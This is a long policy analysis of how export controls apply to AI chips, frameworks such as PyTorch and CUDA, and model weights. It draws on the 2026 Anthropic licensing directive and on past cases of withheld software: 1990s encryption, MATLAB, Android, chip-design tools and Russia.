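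Poor software reduces how much useful work a chip can do. The Ascend 910C's rated speed is 76% of an H100's, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60% as well. Some of the shortfall is probably due to CANN, Huawei's chip software, which Epoch AI considers much less mature than CUDA. The estimates of Huawei's output therefore probably overstate how much useful work its chips can do at present, and better software could recover some of the difference without any more chips.

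### Does efficiency weaken the controls?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that controls on hardware are futile because better software keeps making permitted chips more useful. The opposing view is that efficiency multiplies whatever computing power a developer has, so whoever has more chips still has the advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the US would keep an important advantage because it owned far more chips.

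Both arguments can be right, because they concern different goals. Take two developers who want to train the same model, one with 10,000 chips and the other with 1,000. In the earlier example, they needed 90 days and 900 days. Suppose that new software cuts the arithmetic by two-thirds and both of them adopt it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 90 days | 30 days |
| 1,000 chips | 900 days | 300 days |
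| Gap | 810 days | 270 days |

A government that wants to keep this model out of a rival's hands has lost 600 days of delay. But the larger developer still has ten times the computing power, and can use the 60 days it saved to train a better model. A government that mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead has therefore lost much less, as long as extra computing power keeps producing better models.

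The example assumes that both developers benefit equally. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could copy them, and Epoch AI says that techniques that need less memory bandwidth would help Nvidia as well as Huawei. But some methods help the developer with worse hardware more. Overlapping communication with calculation saves the most time when connections are slow, so it helped more on an H800 than it would have on an H100. A developer might also keep a discovery secret.

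The statements and actions of Chinese companies suggest that more efficient software has not made up for the shortage of chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint. ByteDance probably would not have arranged a $2.5 billion build-out in Malaysia if such software were a good enough substitute.

### The Sunway TaihuLight

Flynn used the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer as an example of how controls can push a country to make its own chips. In 2015 the US refused to let Intel supply processors to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later China unveiled TaihuLight, which had 40,960 Chinese processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

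Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway processors for years, so the refusal cannot have started the project, though it may well have brought more money and urgency. Tianhe-2 is a better test of the refusal's effect. Its engineers replaced the missing Intel chips with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine entered the world ranking in 2018, about three years later than planned.

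TaihuLight was also less useful than its ranking implied. The American computer scientist Jack Dongarra reported in 2016 that it reached 74% of its peak speed on the ranking's main test, which consists mostly of dense matrix arithmetic. On a second test, which depends more on moving data through memory, it reached 0.3% of peak, compared with about 1% for Tianhe-2. Programmers also had to adapt their code to an unfamiliar processor.

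Replacing Nvidia's chips is a much larger task than replacing the finished processors the US withheld in 2015. China needed only about 41,000 substitutes then to build a record-breaking supercomputer, while Huawei would need millions of chips a year. The US and its allies now also restrict the equipment and memory for making them.

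## What software does the law allow a government to restrict?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to software as well as chips. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, covers every item in the US, every item of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain American software or result directly from its use. It also excludes many items, including nearly all open-source code.

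### The published exclusion

Software is outside the EAR if it is "published". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, unclassified software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The same test applies to "technology", which in these regulations means the information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a design document.

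PyTorch meets the definition because anyone can read its source code on GitHub and its licence lets them pass on copies. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies the same reasoning to compiled programs that a project posts publicly, so the ready-to-install version of PyTorch is outside the rules too. A program can count as published even if it is sold, as long as anyone can buy it and buyers may redistribute it. If the licence forbids redistribution, even a free download might not count.

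Software outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is harder to restrict than software that is covered but needs no licence. Most ordinary commercial software is covered and needs no licence for most customers, but the Commerce Department can still require one for a particular buyer, as it does for Huawei through the Entity List. The list does not apply to published code, because that code is outside the EAR.

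Two kinds of published software can remain under the regulations. One is encryption software, which the US government long treated as a military technology. Projects that published encryption code once had to notify BIS and the National Security Agency by email. Since 2021, only projects with non-standard cryptography have had to do so, according to the Linux Foundation's *Understanding US export controls with open source projects* (2020, later updated). The email gives the code's web address, and developers must send another if they move the code, but not if they change it. A framework that uses standard encryption to download files securely does not have to send a notification.

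The other exception covers files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. These stay under the EAR even if someone has posted them online. This narrow exception shows that the Commerce Department can write a rule that brings a particular kind of public file back under control.

### Working with a company on the Entity List

An American developer may work on open-source software with Huawei as long as the work is public. A week after Huawei was added to the Entity List, the Linux Foundation (2019) told its members that the EAR did not cover collaboration on open-source code, attendance at meetings, training or membership fees. A Meta engineer can therefore review code that a Huawei engineer submits to PyTorch, suggest corrections and accept the code.

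Private exchanges are riskier. The Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* advises projects to keep technical discussions public, because information shared privately may not count as published. If the same Meta engineer emailed Huawei an unpublished kernel, or explained on a call how Meta's private training software worked, Meta could need a licence. Paid support raises the same problem when it includes private patches or documents. The rules make some allowance for material awaiting publication, which the foundation relies on when its projects warn selected companies about a security flaw shortly before releasing the fix.

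The foundation has an interest in a generous reading because Huawei is a member, but the text of the regulations clearly supports that reading for public code. The claim about meetings is true only if nobody reveals controlled technology in them.

Showing a company's private, controlled source code to a foreign national in the US also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. An American company may therefore let a Chinese employee in California use a program even if it would need a licence to show them the source code.

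The Treasury enforces sanctions, a separate body of law, against people and organisations on its own lists. Socket's *Linux Foundation Warns Open Source Developers on Sanctions* reports the foundation's advice that exchanging code with a sanctioned party could be an illegal transaction even if no money is involved. The freedom to collaborate with an Entity List company therefore does not extend to everyone the US government has blacklisted.

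| Software or activity | Subject to the EAR? | Licence needed for Huawei? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's public source code and compiled files | No | No |
| Public review of code from a Huawei engineer | No | No |
| Unpublished code or private technical documents | Usually | Usually |
| Nvidia's closed CUDA libraries | Yes | Yes |
| Open model weights with a licence to redistribute | No | No |
| Closed model weights | Probably | Probably |

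BIS has also written a rule that would extend these restrictions to many affiliates of listed companies, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule would affect who can receive closed software, but published code would remain available to the affiliates, as it is to Huawei.

### Where CUDA stands

CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia's licence limits how users may redistribute it. Its closed parts therefore do not count as published software, and they fall under the EAR. Installing PyTorch on a Linux computer with an Nvidia chip normally downloads Nvidia's libraries, which are subject to the EAR, along with PyTorch's own code, which is not.

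Whether an export of CUDA needs a licence depends on how CUDA is classified. The Commerce Control List assigns numbers to items the Commerce Department considers sensitive, and everything else under the EAR is classified as EAR99. Exporters normally classify their own products. Nvidia has long offered CUDA to ordinary Chinese developers without individual licences, which suggests that it is not in a category that requires one for China. The classification hardly matters for Huawei, because even EAR99 items need a licence to be exported to it.

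The government could restrict CUDA without changing the published exclusion. It took a small step in this direction with the November 2026 rule on data centres, which, according to Morrison Foerster, covers advanced chips and "associated software and technology". But most existing software entries for chips cover programs used to develop or produce them, and CUDA is mainly for using them, so BIS would probably need to write a new entry to control CUDA as a whole.

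A foreign program also falls under the EAR if controlled American software makes up more than a set share of its value, which is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed countries. Published code doesn't count towards the American share, so a Chinese company can build a product almost entirely from PyTorch without crossing the threshold.

### Two narrow controls on AI software

The Commerce Department first controlled a specific kind of AI software in January 2020. The rule covered programs for training neural networks to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. It was extremely narrow, because a program was covered only if it let users pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface, adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train a particular type of network on them, and use that network to find the object in new images.

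Exports of the software to every country except Canada needed a licence. BIS put it in a temporary category for items still being considered for the permanent list, and renewed the control in January 2021. A temporary listing lasts at most three years unless BIS gives the software a permanent entry or specially decides to extend the listing. The rule did not apply to public code, as the Linux Foundation pointed out at the time, so researchers could use PyTorch to build the same kind of image detector and publish the result.

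Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that agencies have kept their software controls narrow because broad ones would not work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, requires the government to consider three factors before controlling an emerging technology: how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the US, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. The case for controlling open frameworks is weak on all three. China already has MindSpore and PaddlePaddle, American companies benefit from foreign contributions to PyTorch that a control could reduce, and copies of the frameworks are already widespread.

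The second control, added by the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, was a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to reach that threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used only a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

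Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that let companies based in the US and some allied countries export the weights to most destinations, but not to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also applied to some weights that companies produced abroad with advanced chips. BIS claimed jurisdiction over those weights because of the American technology behind the chips. The use of PyTorch could not have justified that claim, because PyTorch was outside BIS's jurisdiction.

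The diffusion rule's control on model weights exempted open weights of any size and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models each time somebody released a stronger open model. BIS never enforced the control, and it deleted the entry for model weights when it repealed most of the rule.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government went much further on 12 June 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans,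 so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get help with hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy.

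Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

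The order's legal basis was doubtful in several respects. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the department cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that applies to every foreigner.

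It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS did not already have that power.

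The government's best reply would have been that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone a compiled program in the US as a deemed export. The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter covered the models themselves, regardless of what users asked them.

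The essay is less persuasive when it suggests that the published exclusion might have protected Anthropic. The exclusion requires both access and freedom to redistribute. The public could query Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could copy it or pass it on.

No court decided any of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not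 reviewed the directive and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The episode is weak evidence about the government's power over frameworks. Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because they ran on computers it controlled, whereas PyTorch runs on its users' computers. The "is informed" power also applies only to items subject to the EAR, so the department would have to change the exclusion for published software before it could properly send the PyTorch Foundation a similar letter. But Anthropic immediately obeyed an order of doubtful legality, and a company that hosts code might well do the same.

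### Source code as speech

US courts have had to decide whether the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers computer code. The two main cases were about encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, and the government told him he needed a licence. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The panel held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts very rarely allow.

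The panel's decision is not binding, though it is often quoted as if it were settled law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it a few months later, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a new ruling on the main question.

*Junger v. Daley* did produce a binding precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department would let him export a printed chapter containing the code, but not the same code in electronic form. The EAR still partly reflect that distinction. They don't cover encryption source code in a printed book, and they treat the electronic version separately. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to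 exchange ideas.

The Sixth Circuit still left the government room to restrict code. Source code also makes a computer do something, and a rule aimed at that function faces a more lenient test than a rule aimed at ideas. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not burden speech much more than necessary. The court sent Junger's case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test. A year later, the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was speech.

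The Sixth Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Meta, Google and the Linux Foundation are based in California, where the Bernstein panel's decision no longer counts as precedent. A court there would probably still find both cases persuasive. It would also have to consider how the government wrote the restriction. A ban on publishing any new PyTorch code would be much harder to defend than a rule against giving private help to a listed company.

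Litigation over gun files has not settled the matter either. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend a State Department restriction on publishing such files while a lawsuit continued, largely because suspending it might harm national security. The court did not decide the free-speech question. The government later argued that the challenge was moot because the State Department no longer regulated exports of the files, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

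Most U.S. sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the president from using the act to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this amendment when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

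PyTorch's source code could reasonably count as informational material under the Berman Amendment, since people read it to learn how the software works, but the government could argue that it is a tool. The Treasury has also generally applied the amendment's protection to existing material rather than to work produced for a sanctioned customer. The protection might therefore cover the current version of a framework but not custom improvements to it. The amendment limits sanctions and does not apply to the EAR, which rest on a different statute.

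### What the Commerce Department or Congress could change

The Commerce Department could narrow the published exclusion without Congress. The scope section of the EAR describes how much of its legal authority the department has used, and expressly leaves open how far that authority extends. BIS could quickly add a paragraph for machine-learning frameworks beside the ones for encryption and gun files, because the 2018 act lets it issue final rules without first inviting public comments. The Linux Foundation thinks ending the exclusion would be a major policy change, and knew of no discussion of such a change when it wrote its current guidance.

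Such a rule would be hard to write. A website open to Americans is normally open to everyone, so PyTorch's maintainers would have to check the nationality of each person who wanted the code and forbid them to share it, and the project would no longer be open source. The rule would restrict far more speech than the encryption rules in Junger's case, and the government would have to explain what it gained by withholding new versions of PyTorch from rivals that already had earlier ones.

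Opponents would have fewer legal arguments against an export rule than against most regulations. Congress exempted export controls from much of the law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger would mainly have to argue that the rule violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. Cremean notes that courts also tend to defer to the government on exports. Legion argued that the June directive exceeded the statute, and a challenger could make the same argument if BIS declared public code an export-controlled technology without applying the statute's tests.

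A more modest option is to restrict the work Americans do for a foreign company rather than the code itself. BIS set a precedent in October 2022, when it began to require licences for Americans who support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even when everything they supply is outside the EAR. It could try a similar rule for engineers who help Huawei adapt a framework to its Ascend chips. The rule would carry fairly little constitutional risk if it covered only paid, private work. Public code review would be a harder case, because a reviewer's comments are plainly speech.

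Congress could settle some of these disputes by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government more power over cloud computing and hosted models. Congress could also repeal the Berman Amendment or order BIS to control frameworks, but any resulting restrictions would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

### China's draft controls

China has begun to build its own controls. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), issued with the science ministry on 16 October, proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern biomedicine and solar power.

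The proposal includes computing clusters, which brings it close to covering the software stack. Chinese companies have had to learn how to train models on thousands of domestic chips at once, and much of that knowledge is in private software that divides up work and recovers from faults. An annex to the announcement sets out the scope of each technology.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports, including deals already under way, on the day of the announcement. A company must register when it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. It must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The registration requirement lasts until the revised list takes effect. For now the ministries are collecting information about the newly listed technologies, but the proposed revision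 would let them refuse some exports.

The draft does not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. European export rules also exclude software in the public domain. Although the US and China are trying to deny each other advanced AI technology, neither has restricted public code.

The difference between the two exemptions could matter for code that is not yet public. An American company can generally move unclassified code it owns outside the EAR by posting it publicly. China's exclusion describes technology that is already public, so a company such as Huawei cannot rely on that wording alone to open a private training system, particularly since an open-source licence permits people abroad to use the software, and companies must register licensing for foreign use.

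## What happened when other software was withheld?

No government has yet tried to withhold an AI framework, so the best evidence comes from other software that governments and companies have withheld since the 1990s.

### Encryption in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption programs only if the keys were short. A key is the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles a message. The usual limit of 40 bits allowed about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days by using about 120 workstations to try them.

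Source code was much harder to contain. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email-encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon reached foreign computers. Customs officials investigated him for three years, but prosecutors brought no charges.

The rules did not cover printed books, so campaigners exported code on paper. Finney (1996) describes scanning, correcting, compiling and testing a printed program for DES, then the US government's standard cipher. The program compiled after about fifty minutes of corrections but failed its first test, and a closer look revealed another mistake in the printed listing. *Publish and be scanned*, in The Irish Times, reports that European activists used the same method in 1997 for a new version of PGP, whose 6,000 pages of source code filled 12 volumes.

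In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, hoffmang9, who took part in the American half of this effort, recalls secretly packing a copy of the PGP book for another activist to send abroad by FedEx. The Commerce Department telephoned soon after the delivery slip appeared on a Swedish website. Export controls on cryptography lasted until 2000, although hoffmang9 writes that the parcel ended them. The government had also anticipated this loophole, and its December 1996 rules, which Karn (1997) quotes, reserved the right to control printed material that a computer could scan.

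May (1996) doubted that anyone had ever got encryption code from a book in order to use it. That was probably right, since people abroad could already download similar code. The books mattered mainly because they made the rule look absurd.

Foreign companies also wrote their own products. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors while the export controls did nothing to reduce anyone's access to encryption. Under pressure from these companies and from the court rulings on source code, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000. It let companies sell encryption of any key length to most customers after a single review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government.

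The controls did have one lasting effect. Browsers sold abroad had weak encryption, and most people used the encryption their browser came with. Many websites kept accepting the short "export-grade" keys long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick browsers into using them.

This effect would be hard to reproduce with PyTorch. AI developers choose and install their own frameworks, so few would accept a weakened export edition when they could keep the full one. They also don't need a scanner, because the code is already on their computers.

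### MATLAB at two Harbin universities

MATLAB is a closed program for engineering calculations and simulations, made by the American company MathWorks. In June 2020 the Commerce Department added two universities with military ties, Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, to the Entity List. Their entries cover every item subject to the EAR and carry a presumption that the department will refuse a licence, as reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*. MathWorks emailed users at both universities that it could no longer give them technical or customer support, according to CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020). They also lost access to the program.

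In *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software*, students told Lew and Xue that they had other options, including open-source ones. For ordinary calculations, replacements were available immediately. GNU Octave, a free program, runs much MATLAB code unchanged, and free Python libraries do the same mathematics. Simulink, MathWorks's tool for simulating control systems such as an aircraft's autopilot, is harder to replace because engineers have to rebuild each model and check that it still behaves correctly.

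Another listed university, Beihang University in Beijing, got around the ban by obtaining MATLAB and Adobe's design software through Chinese middlemen, according to tender documents described in a newspaper report that CNAS, a Washington think tank, republished. Trade lawyers called this a common way to evade the rules.

A Chinese substitute for MATLAB also appeared. In *What do you think about the complete plagiarism of MATLAB*, a post on MathWorks's own forum, the user happy (2025) shared screenshots and accused a company called Suzhou Tongyuan of imitating MATLAB after the 2020 ban. Another user replied that reproducing what a program does without using its code isn't plagiarism. The exchange is weak evidence of the substitute's quality, but it suggests that a Chinese company produced something recognisably similar within about five years. Tongyuan's product uses Julia, an open-source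 language that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so public American code helped the company build its substitute.

MathWorks could lock the universities out because MATLAB, unlike PyTorch, checks for a valid licence. The substitutes the students mentioned are open source, like PyTorch.

### Huawei and Android

Google stopped supplying its Android apps and services for new Huawei phones in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei could keep using Android's open-source code, so its new phones still worked. But buyers outside China considered Google Maps and Gmail necessities, according to KrASIA's *Huawei's overseas retreat squeezes Chinese rivals*. In September 2019, Huawei launched its Mate 30 phones without saying when they would go on sale abroad.

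Huawei was preparing for its international smartphone shipments to fall by 40% to 60%, according to TechCentral's *Huawei braces for sharp decline in smartphone sales* (2019). Its total shipments fell by 81%, from 189.7 million phones in 2020 to 35 million in 2021, according to estimates by the consultancy Omdia in Online News Technology's *Huawei loses more than 80% of its market share during 2021* (2022).

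Most of that collapse had other causes. PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%* notes that in May 2020 the US also barred factories that used American technology from making Huawei's advanced chips. The rule took full effect that September. In November Huawei sold its Honor brand, which removed Honor's phones from its figures.

Sales in China help separate the effect of losing Google's apps from other causes, because the apps were mostly unavailable there anyway. In the second quarter of 2020, before the chip rule took effect, Huawei's shipments abroad were 27% lower than a year earlier, while its shipments in China were 8% higher. The pandemic was cutting phone sales almost everywhere, so the missing apps account for only part of the fall abroad.

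By the end of the year the difference had disappeared. TechNode (2021) reports that Huawei shipped 33 million phones worldwide in the fourth quarter, down 41%, which implies about 56 million a year earlier. Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* (2021) shows a fall from 33.3 million to 18.8 million in China alone. Subtracting the Chinese figures leaves about 23 million phones abroad in late 2019 and 14 million in late 2020:

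| Huawei phone shipments, change from a year earlier | China | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2020 | +8% | −27% |
| October to December 2020 | −44% | About −37% |

The last figure is rough because it combines two firms' estimates. Even so, Huawei was now losing sales at least as fast in China, where Google's apps made no difference, as it was abroad. The chip shortage was damaging its business everywhere, so it had become a bigger problem than the loss of Google's software, which had damaged only foreign sales.

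Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and put it on phones in June 2021. The early phone versions still used Android's open code to run Android apps. Huawei did not release a public version that dropped Android apps altogether until October 2024, so replacing Android took more than five years. Huawei relied on that open code to keep selling phones in the meantime. The new system has done well in China, where Huawei could persuade developers to rewrite their apps, but it has not restored the company's old position abroad.

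Someone cut off from PyTorch's maintainers would be better off than Huawei was, because a framework does not depend on an app store.

### Chip-design software

A chip can have billions of transistors, too many for engineers to lay out by hand, so they describe in code what the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the description into a network of logic gates, places the gates, connects them with wires, and checks that signals arrive on time. The three leading suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the Oregon-based division of a German company.

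The first control was narrow. In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) restricted software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel that carries it, so less current leaks. The Commerce Department considered this design key to chips of 3 nanometres and below, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. implements new controls on advanced semiconductor tech* (2022). The control followed an agreement among the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group, and was due to take effect that October (Arnold & Porter, 2022).

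Chip companies were unsure which programs the rule on chip-design software covered, because one program may handle both old and new transistors. Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022) reports that STMicroelectronics asked for a clearer definition, and that another group wanted confirmation that some tools for the new transistors could fall outside the rule. The immediate effect on China was probably small, because Chinese factories could not yet make chips with the new transistors.

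The second control was far broader. In late May 2025, BIS sent "is informed" letters to all three companies. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), Cadence's letter required a licence for two general categories of EDA software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the three companies suspended sales and access. Together they had more than 70% of China's EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

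The cut-off lasted about six weeks. Cadence and Siemens received their letters on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. Synopsys learned on 2 July that BIS had withdrawn the restrictions (Synopsys, 2025). The next day, Tony Hemmelgarn, the head of Siemens's industrial software business, wrote that the company had restored full access (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Cadence was still reconnecting its customers.

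The US had used the software to bargain with China. According to Tom's Hardware, it lifted the restrictions in exchange for Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The research firm Trivium China (2025) had thought the restrictions looked more like a negotiating tactic, because a lasting ban would be so disruptive. It is plausible that a lasting ban would have been that disruptive, but the restrictions ended too soon to test this. A company in the middle of a design could wait six weeks, and installed tools may well have kept working.

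Huawei has been under restrictions since 2019, so its experience is a longer test. In 2023 it said that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips of 14 nanometres and above. Leading factories had reached 14 nanometres almost a decade earlier. In November 2026 Huawei linked several Chinese companies' tools into a chain and tried it on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The head of Phlexing, which makes two of the tools, called this an industry first. Phlexing has an obvious interest in saying so, and its tools do only part of the checking. One measures electrical effects in the wiring and the other tests the power supply.

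Chinese EDA software still has other gaps. Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, is paying about $33 million for control of Easy-Logic, which specialises in simplifying digital circuits, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026). *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's latest deals are also meant to fill gaps in placement, routing and verification. These are central steps in designing an AI chip. Chinese suppliers may find an opening in tools for stacked, three-dimensional chips, which Huawei hopes will make up for its lack of advanced lithography machines. But analysts interviewed for *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) said the suppliers still faced great difficulty. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in 2026 that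 Chinese chip designers still depended on Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

The US did not bring back the 2025 restrictions in its big rule of November 2026. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names no new control on EDA software. Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule mentions chip design in its title, but the changes it lists there concern which designers' chips a factory may make. BIS could still restrict a supplier by private letter, as it did in 2025. Synopsys wants to sell more in China, and in October 2026 it was looking for Chinese AI companies to help it build tools like the ones it is developing with OpenAI, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026).

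Suppliers of EDA software have much more leverage over their customers than PyTorch's maintainers have over its users. EDA customers need regular updates to match each factory's process, and a mistake can ruin an expensive production run. An AI developer who finds a bug in an old framework can usually fix the code and run it again.

### Russia after 2022

Microsoft, Oracle, the German company SAP and many other suppliers suspended sales in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The EU and the US later banned supplying Russian customers with many kinds of business software and related services.

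Russia had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign software since the mid-2010s, with mixed results (Atlantic Council, *Russia's Digital Tech Isolationism*, 2024). Internet Governance Project (2021) found little use of domestic substitutes months before the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022, Vladimir Putin ordered government bodies to remove foreign software from critical infrastructure by the end of 2024. State companies had later deadlines of January 2025 for operating systems and office programs and January 2026 for databases (Re: Russia, 2025).

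Estimates of Russia's progress in replacing foreign software differ widely. Officially, 51.1% of organisations in key sectors had moved to Russian software for core production and management by the end of 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is stripping out foreign-made software*. But in a survey at about the same time, over 70% of companies still used some foreign business software, and 32% of respondents said they saw no Russian equivalent, as dev.ua's *Import substitution failed* reports. The 51.1% and 70% figures could both be accurate, because a company can replace its main system and keep foreign programs for everything else. Naumen, which ran the survey, sells Russian business software, so it may have had a reason to emphasise how much remained to replace.

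Installed programs can stay in use for years, as with backup software, which copies a company's data in case of failure. About 70% of Russian companies in sectors such as banking and oil still used foreign backup products four years after the invasion of Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Still Relies on Western Backup Software* (2026). The American company Veeam had the largest share, at 32%.

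Piracy is harder to measure. PC Gamer's *As the games industry freezes out Russia, Russians double-down on piracy* describes a survey in which seven in ten respondents admitted to pirating at least one game in 2022. A company can pirate an office program in much the same way, but not a cloud service that runs on the supplier's computers, and it may not trust an unofficial security update.

Companies also had trouble with open-source software. About a quarter of those surveyed by the consultancy B1 had abandoned their open-source projects, according to bne IntelliNews' *Open-source code software*, mostly because of security flaws, missing features or the cost of connecting the software to their other systems. Many companies instead mix Russian and imported programs, which raises maintenance costs, bne IntelliNews reports.

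The B1 survey suggests that permission to fork code is of little use to a company without engineers who can maintain it. A small Russian AI company might well struggle with an abandoned framework, but large Chinese developers already employ people who write and repair this kind of software.

### The threat to control "critical software"

In October 2025 Donald Trump threatened China with a software ban that could have been broader than the one on Russia. China had just announced new restrictions on rare earth exports. Trump replied on 10 October that from 1 November the US would add a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and control exports of "any and all critical software", Fortune (2025) reports. Techstrong IT notes that he did not define the phrase, and according to S&P Global he told reporters there might be "a lot more" to come.

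Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a truce. China suspended its new rare-earth rules for a year, and the US suspended its rule on affiliates of Entity List companies. The 1 November deadline passed without the extra tariff or the software controls.

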